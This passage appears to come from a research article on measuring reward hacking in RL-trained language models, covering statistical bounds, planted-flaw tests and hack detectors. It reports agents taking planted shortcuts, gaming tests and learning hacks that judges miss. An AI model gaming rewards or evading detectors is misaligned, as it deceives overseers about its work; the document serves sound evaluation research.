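At the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a smaller penalty can't lower the average reward. Differentiating the formula for $\pi_\star$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\star}[r(y)] \;=\; -\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\star}[r(y)]}{\beta^2} \;\le\; 0$$

If a run with $\beta = 0.05$ ends with a lower reward than one with $\beta = 0.1$, the first run has not reached the reward possible under its weaker penalty. A drop in reward during training is a similar sign. The models that Golechha and colleagues trained went through such a collapse before they learned to hack again. This check applies only to the measured reward, because the hacking rate can fall for a good reason, such as the policy learning to do the task.

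A gradient search uses estimates of how each token affects the reward, while reinforcement learning uses only the final scores. If reinforcement learning still finds higher-scoring outputs, something may be wrong with the gradients. The comparison is fair only if both methods can produce the same outputs, and they could not when GRPO beat the token search of Tiwari and colleagues. A fairer version would start the gradient search from the policy's best outputs and let it delete tokens as well as replace them.

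Even then, the sign is weaker for text than for images, because a gradient only approximates the effect of swapping one token for another. When Tamber and colleagues attacked the unhardened reward model, word swaps proposed by a language model needed about half as many steps as swaps chosen with gradients. Masked gradients could explain this, but the language model may just have proposed better words.

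### Planting a flaw

Carlini and colleagues advise testing any new attack on a deliberately broken model. Zimmermann and colleagues later did this for published image defenses, and most of the original attacks failed the test. A tester can do the same with a reward by adding a bonus for some worthless output and running the usual search for hacks. If the search misses the planted flaw, it could have missed real ones too.

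Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) effectively ran such a test in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using models that answer questions about images. Their reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for everything else. With a 2-billion-parameter model, GRPO was the slowest of three algorithms to reach a high reward, and RLOO, which compares each output with the average of the others in its group, was the fastest. Across model sizes, a judge classified 48% to 53% of the outputs as hacks after training with GRPO and 67% to 68% after training with RLOO.

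Yao and colleagues conclude that GRPO is the safest choice when a reward may be flawed. The same result gives testers a reason to prefer RLOO, because a run without hacking is better evidence if the algorithm exploits flaws quickly. The ranking also depends on the model. The third algorithm, DAPO, had a hacking rate of 67.2% with the 2-billion-parameter model and 45.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one, so a tester should validate the search at the model size the test is meant to cover.

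The hacking rate also depends on the agent and the prompt. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. A Claude Opus agent took them in 76.1% of runs and a Kimi agent in 20.8%. At those rates, a tester would need three independent runs with the Claude agent, or 13 with the Kimi agent, to have at least a 95% chance of seeing one take a shortcut. Adding a rule to the prompt about valid solutions lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, though the shortcuts were still there.

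A more informative version would use many planted flaws, some rarer than others, but this is so far only a proposal. Suppose a search finds every planted flaw that the base policy exploits at least once in 1,000 attempts, and none that it exploits less than once in 100,000. If the same search finds no real exploits, that is evidence only against common ones. The number of planted flaws also matters, because a search that finds 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of similar flaws. Someone other than the tester should choose the flaws, so that nobody tunes the search to find them. Real flaws may still be harder to find than any a person would think of planting.

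### What zero hacks in 3,000 rollouts means

Suppose a tester samples $n$ outputs from a finished policy and finds no hacks. If the true hacking rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 rollouts, the limit is 0.1%. A policy at the limit would still hack about 1,000 times in a million tasks. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 clean rollouts.

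The calculation assumes that the policy's rollouts are independent and come from prompts like those it will be given later. A tester who draws 100 outputs for each of 30 prompts also has 3,000 rollouts, but has tested only 30 prompts. If the policy always hacked on 5% of prompts and never on the rest, this test would still have a 21% chance of finding nothing.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best test result also overstates the evidence. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a hacking rate of 0.1%, and each is tested independently on 3,000 rollouts. There is a 40% chance that at least one shows no hacking. A developer who picks that checkpoint should test it again on new rollouts before quoting the limit of 0.1%.

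The limit also applies only to the policy that produced the outputs, not to one trained for longer, with a smaller KL penalty or from another base model. Judging those policies requires evidence about the reward, which the targeted searches and planted flaws are meant to provide.

The overall rate can also be low even when many of the gains in reward come from hacks. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the share of hacks among outputs that score higher than the starting model's. If 1% of all outputs are hacks and only 5% score higher than the starting model's, up to a fifth of those higher-scoring outputs could be hacks.

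### Hacks that the detector misses

These limits assume that the tester recognizes every hack. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested how well models recognize hacks using TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding transcripts, about half of which contain hacks. The best model they tried, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

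The TRACE paper describes the 63% as the share of hacks detected, but the metric it defines is macro F1, which averages a score for hacks with one for clean transcripts. A coin flip would get about 50% on an even mix, so the result for single transcripts is very poor. Software engineers checked the labels, and the researchers dropped transcripts that failed this review. TRACE therefore can't show how often models miss hacks that people miss too.

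In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) compared six models as detectors on several datasets. The two best models with full coverage were right more than 93% of the time overall. But on TRACE and MALT, another collection of long transcripts in which agents use tools, the share of hacks that the four strongest models caught was 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in many ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause.

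Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite correctly judged 82.5% of the combined TRACE and MALT transcripts. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have been right on at least about 68% of TRACE, which looks much better than GPT-5.2's result on single transcripts. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and measures, but it suggests that a catch rate applies only to the combination of model, prompt and data used to measure it.

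Testers therefore need to measure their detector's catch rate on known hacks that resemble what their own policy might do. Suppose the detector catches 160 of 200 such hacks. Its catch rate is about 80%, but with a sample of that size it could plausibly be as low as 74%. If the tester then finds no hacks in 3,000 rollouts, the upper limit on the hacking rate is 0.1%/0.74, or about 0.14%, instead of the 0.1% it would be if the detector caught every hack.

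False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. Gemini wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean transcripts, the lowest rate of the six models. At that rate, 3,000 clean rollouts would produce about 66 false alarms, so someone must read the flagged outputs before reporting zero hacks. Reading them doesn't reveal the hacks that the detector missed. Finding no hacks in 300 unflagged outputs would, by itself, show only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged outputs are hacks.

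When nobody can read all the flagged outputs, a standard correction from epidemiology gives an estimate. Let $s$ be the share of hacks that the detector catches, $c$ the share of clean outputs that it passes, and $\theta$ the true hacking rate. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives, the share of outputs that it flags is

$$p = s\,\theta + (1-c)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

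With $s = 0.80$ and $c = 0.98$, a detector that flags 5% of outputs implies a hacking rate of 3.8%. If it flags only 1%, the formula gives an impossible rate of −1.3%, which must be due to either chance or a wrong value of $c$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in $s$ and $c$ as well as in $p$.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can be badly wrong if the tester measures $s$ and $c$ on outputs unlike the policy's. For instance, a detector might catch 90% of hacks in short transcripts but 65% in the policy's long ones, with 1% false alarms in both. If the true hacking rate is 10%, the detector flags 7.4% of outputs, and correcting with the figures for short transcripts gives an estimate of 7.2%. The error grows as $s + c - 1$ shrinks, so it is worst for weak detectors.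 Training can create the same mismatch, because a policy rewarded for convincing hacks may learn the ones a judge tends to miss.

Hidden tests can find some hacks in code without a judge, but *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming agents, found that they are not foolproof. Some agents also cheated but still failed some visible tests, so a study of only fully correct programs will miss those cases. Evaluators can also close a suspected loophole and rerun the evaluation. According to NIST, when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.

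### A claim that others can check

A developer who had done all this could publish a claim like the following, in which every figure is invented:

> Policy P was trained from base model B with 600 steps of GRPO at $\beta = 0.05$, and its KL divergence from B is 12 nats. It wrote one answer to each of 3,000 new prompts. Detector D flagged 70 answers, and two readers found no hacks among them. D catches 160 of 200 known hacks in similar answers, so P's hacking rate on such prompts is below about 0.14%. Three searches for hacks ran on 200 of the prompts without a KL limit. One used a policy trained to find the reward model's mistakes, one used word swaps from a language model, and one used token swaps chosen with gradients. Together they found hacks on 68 prompts, which the same readers confirmed. Doubling the search budget added one more prompt. The searches also found 18 of 20 planted flaws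 and missed the two rarest. The 0.14% bound does not apply to longer training, a smaller $\beta$ or another base model.

The policy in this example rarely hacks, although its reward model has exploits on at least a third of the prompts. A developer could reasonably release the policy for low-stakes work but refuse to train it further against the same reward model.

Testing of this kind takes a lot of compute, but not a prohibitive amount. Bukharin and colleagues needed 224 GPU-hours for conventional training, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Two rounds of attack and repair with Adv-RM tripled the total. A single attack without repair takes 192 GPU-hours, which would add about 86% to the compute for conventional training. The most demanding test that Tamber and colleagues ran took about 24 hours on one GPU for each 3-billion-parameter reward model, while training such a model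 with their combined hardening took about 36 GPU-hours.

People's time may cost more than the computation. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defenses for the 2018 ICLR study took five times as long as attacking them. Developers who release the reward model, the training environments and the search code would spare outside testers most of the rebuilding.
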